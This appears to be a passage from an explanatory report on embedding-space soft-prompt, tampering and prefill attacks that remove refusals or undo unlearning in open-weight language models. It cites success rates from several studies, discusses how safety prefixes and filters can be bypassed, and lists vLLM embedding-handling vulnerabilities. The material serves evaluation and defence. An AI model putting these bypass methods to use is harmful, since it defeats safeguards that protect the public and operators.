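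An attacker with a downloaded copy of the model could use that copy, but the server matters if it offers something more, such as faster hardware, private data or tools that can act on other systems. It also matters to an operator who relies on filters, because a text filter can't read a request sent as vectors. Projecting the vectors onto their nearest tokens would expose an attack like that of Li and colleagues, in which the harmful request stays legible. However, Khashabi and colleagues showed that other soft prompts can project to irrelevant text. Filtering the model's replies avoids this problem.

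More people may be able to send vectors than an operator expects. According to vLLM's *Security*, clients can also supply ready-made embeddings for images, audio and video. These skip the encoder, so they aren't limited to vectors that a real image could produce. vLLM's built-in access key doesn't protect every address through which the server can run the model, and vLLM recommends putting a separate program in front of the server to pass on only approved kinds of request.

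### The cost of removing refusals

Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals in several ways, so the risk from soft prompts depends on how they compare with the other methods. Schwinn and colleagues compared a universal soft prompt with fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. They trained the prompt on 130 AdvBench requests and fine-tuned the model with a memory-saving form of LoRA on a separate set of harmful conversations. They tested both on the remaining 390 AdvBench requests.

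| Method | Training steps | Success on unseen requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50 | 88.8% |
| Soft prompt | 30 | 88.8% |
| Soft prompt | 90 | 93.6% |

The soft prompt needed a quarter of the memory and no examples of harmful answers. The embedding attacks raised the toxicity of the replies more than fine-tuning did.

The difference in success is small, about 365 requests compared with 346, and keyword-scoring errors could account for it. The 93.6% is also higher than the 89.7% that the best final prompt reached on the same split in the main experiments, perhaps because training stopped at a better moment. Schwinn and colleagues report only one fine-tuning set-up, and a different one might have scored higher. The evidence for lower memory use is therefore stronger than the evidence for a higher success rate.

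A later comparison reverses the 2024 study's ranking, with embedding attacks needing more passes through the model than fine-tuning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 600 forward and 600 backward passes for each embedding attack. Its summary gives 1 to 16 of each for fine-tuning, although some of the listed runs had up to 50 steps. One fine-tuning pass can cover a batch of 64 examples, so pass counts don't translate directly into computing time. The tasks and set-ups also differed from those in the 2024 study. Both methods need little enough computation that the difference doesn't determine who can attack an 8-billion-weight model.

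### Tampering attacks as a safety test

Che and colleagues were mainly interested in what such attacks can tell an evaluator. A test that only sends prompts shows the worst behaviour that those prompts happened to find, and the true worst case may be much worse. They therefore compared five attacks that choose input text with six tampering attacks, which alter a model's internal vectors or its weights:

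- The text attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, PAIR and a handwritten prompt.
- Two tampering attacks changed vectors while the model ran. One perturbed the embeddings of a fixed introductory text, and the other perturbed activations in an inner layer.
- The other four changed the weights. One deleted the least important weights, one fine-tuned on harmless text, and two fine-tuned on biology papers, with LoRA or with all the weights.

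Only one of the 11 attacks optimised embeddings, and it limited how far it could change them, so it was weaker than an unconstrained soft prompt. All the attacks were universal, which makes it less likely that a successful one itself contained the answers.

The main experiments used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with eight unlearning methods to forget hazardous biology. The table shows their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about that subject, where guessing would give about 25%. Representation rerouting is another name for circuit breakers.

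| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering, especially fine-tuning, brought back most of the knowledge that representation rerouting was meant to remove. A developer who tested the method only with text would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. TAR resisted tampering best, but it left the model barely usable, with a conversation score of 0.12 compared with 0.78 for the original. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's published reports of its safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering attacks, even though anyone who downloaded those models could carry them out.

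They also asked whether tampering attacks predict how a model will hold up against text attacks that its developers haven't seen. Across the 65 models, the success of the text attacks was positively correlated with the success of the embedding attack, the attack on activations, the deletion of weights and harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as a cautious upper estimate of the knowledge that text attacks could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of its two versions recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack.

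Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then ran a private attack whose workings the rest of the team didn't know. The correlations were weaker, and only weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning still clearly correlated with the attack's success. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or exceeded the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. An embedding attack is therefore somewhat useful as an early warning, but fine-tuning gives a safer estimate of the worst case.

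The 65 models are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all of them came from one base model and 64 were successive versions from eight training runs. For refusals, Che and colleagues had only nine models and found no clear evidence that the success of tampering attacks reliably correlates with the success of text attacks. Tampering did correlate well with Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads a request over several messages.

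### When the user sets the opening words

People who run a model themselves can also set the opening words of its reply, which needs no gradients, training or vectors. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested this on 50 open-weight models from six providers, using 179 plainly harmful requests and 23 kinds of opening with five variants each. It counted a reply as a success only if two judge models both rated it as substantially helpful with the request.

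At least one opening worked for almost every request on nearly all the models. The most resistant of the large recent models, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, still gave harmful answers to 75% of requests. With so many attempts, judge errors could add up, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a set opening. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, but most of the other large recent models refused far more consistently, which shows that the openings had an effect of their own.

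The single best kind of opening succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests for five of the six large recent models. It succeeded on about 32% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, and an opening written specifically for that model raised this to 54.8%. Within a model family, larger models were generally no more resistant. The tests included DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, whereas the embedding-space experiments used models with at most 9 billion. Set openings are therefore much better evidence than soft prompts that refusals are fragile in the largest open-weight models.

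An agreeable opening that named the subject of the request succeeded 47.1% of the time on average. If Schwinn and colleagues inserted such an opening before scoring each reply, it could explain a good part of their 2024 soft-prompt scores.

Set openings can make answers worse. On gpt-oss 120B, openings that made the model skip its reasoning lowered its accuracy on a mathematics test from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points. An opening written for that model lowered it by 4.8 points. Struppek and colleagues also compared harmful answers produced with set openings to those from "uncensored" versions of the models, which other people had made by removing the refusal direction from the weights. A judge model compared the answers, but nobody checked whether they were correct. It chose the answers with set openings in 86.9% of comparisons for gpt-oss, but the uncensored model's answers in 85.8%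 and 92.2% of comparisons for two versions of Qwen3-Next.

### How much soft prompts add to the risk

For someone who already has the weights, soft prompts add little. Setting the opening words of the model's response is easier and needs less powerful hardware than training a soft prompt. Fine-tuning is also cheap. Many people don't need to attack a model because others have already published uncensored versions. Struppek and colleagues used one, based on Gemma 3 27B, to write most of their openings.

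The argument for taking soft prompts more seriously is that they are small and don't change the model's weights. One person can train a few vectors and share them as a tiny file, and the recipient needs only software that accepts vectors. Because the weights stay the same, a soft prompt can't permanently damage the model's abilities as fine-tuning can, and an operator who compares the weights with the developer's originals would find no change.

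These advantages are smaller than they look for private misuse. A LoRA file is also small compared with the model, and its user can switch it off. A soft prompt fits only the model it was trained for, so each new release needs newly trained vectors. Someone misusing a model on their own computer also has no reason to care whether the weights pass an inspection.

Soft prompts pose a greater danger on a shared server that accepts embeddings. One user could use them to remove refusals for a single request without changing the model for anyone else, and the operator would see neither altered weights nor suspicious text. Elsewhere, soft prompts matter more as a test of a model's safeguards than as an added danger.

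### Why a safety prefix doesn't bind the person running the model

A safety prefix protects an honest operator against users, because the operator's software adds the prefix's vectors after the user has sent the request. A user who can send only text, images or sound can try to counteract the vectors but can't remove them. Someone who runs the model locally can omit the prefix, which takes no training or technical skill.

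This is not a drawback for DefensiveTokens, because the developers who use them want the protection. But a company that released an open-weight model with a safety prefix to prevent misuse would be relying on the cooperation of the people it wanted to restrain. The same is true of separate filters, since a local user can disable them, as Struppek and colleagues note. Refusals trained into the weights at least take some effort to remove, though often not much.

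Embedding endpoints fall in between. vLLM describes two interfaces. In the first, the client must supply the whole prompt as embeddings, including any system prompt, so the prefix is missing unless the operator's software inserts it. The second lets the client place vectors inside an ordinary conversation, so an operator could keep a prefix in front of them. But an attacker who obtained the prefix could include it while training their own vectors to cancel its effect.

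Tampered files are a separate risk. Anyone who can alter the files an operator loads can change the weights or the prefix, and vLLM doesn't cryptographically verify that its cached files are intact when it loads them.

### Flaws in the software that handles embeddings

The publicly recorded security problems with prompt embeddings are ordinary software bugs. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in vLLM from November 2025. vLLM didn't check users' embeddings carefully enough before loading them, so malformed data could corrupt the server's memory and crash it, and might have let an attacker run code on it. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, gives the bug a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

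The repair took several attempts:

| Published | Affected versions of vLLM | Severity | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.10.2 until 0.11.1 | High (8.8) | Too little checking of users' embeddings |
| January 2026 | 0.10.2 until 0.13.0 | High (8.8) | The first repair only switched the feature off by default |
| August 2026 | 0.20.2 (pre-release) until 0.26.0 | Medium | Simultaneous inputs could get past the later check |

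According to the January advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), servers with the feature switched on could still crash. The August flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), also affects only servers that accept prompt embeddings. Its listed impact is a limited loss of availability, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as medium in *CVE-2026-73557* (2026).

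These flaws arise while the server unpacks the data, before the language model processes any of it, so they are not jailbreaks. A fully repaired server would still accept a soft prompt that removes refusals, because that prompt is valid data, and even perfect refusals by the model would not prevent a crash caused by one of these bugs. The same feature exposes both problems, and leaving it off for untrusted users prevents them.

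The advisories describe what an attacker could do and report no actual attacks. In their studies, Schwinn, Che, Struppek and their colleagues don't document any harmful use of soft prompts outside experiments either, but they weren't looking for it. Misuse would also be hard to detect, because the developer has no record of how people use a downloaded model, and a reader can't tell from a harmful text whether a soft prompt, fine-tuning or a set opening produced it.
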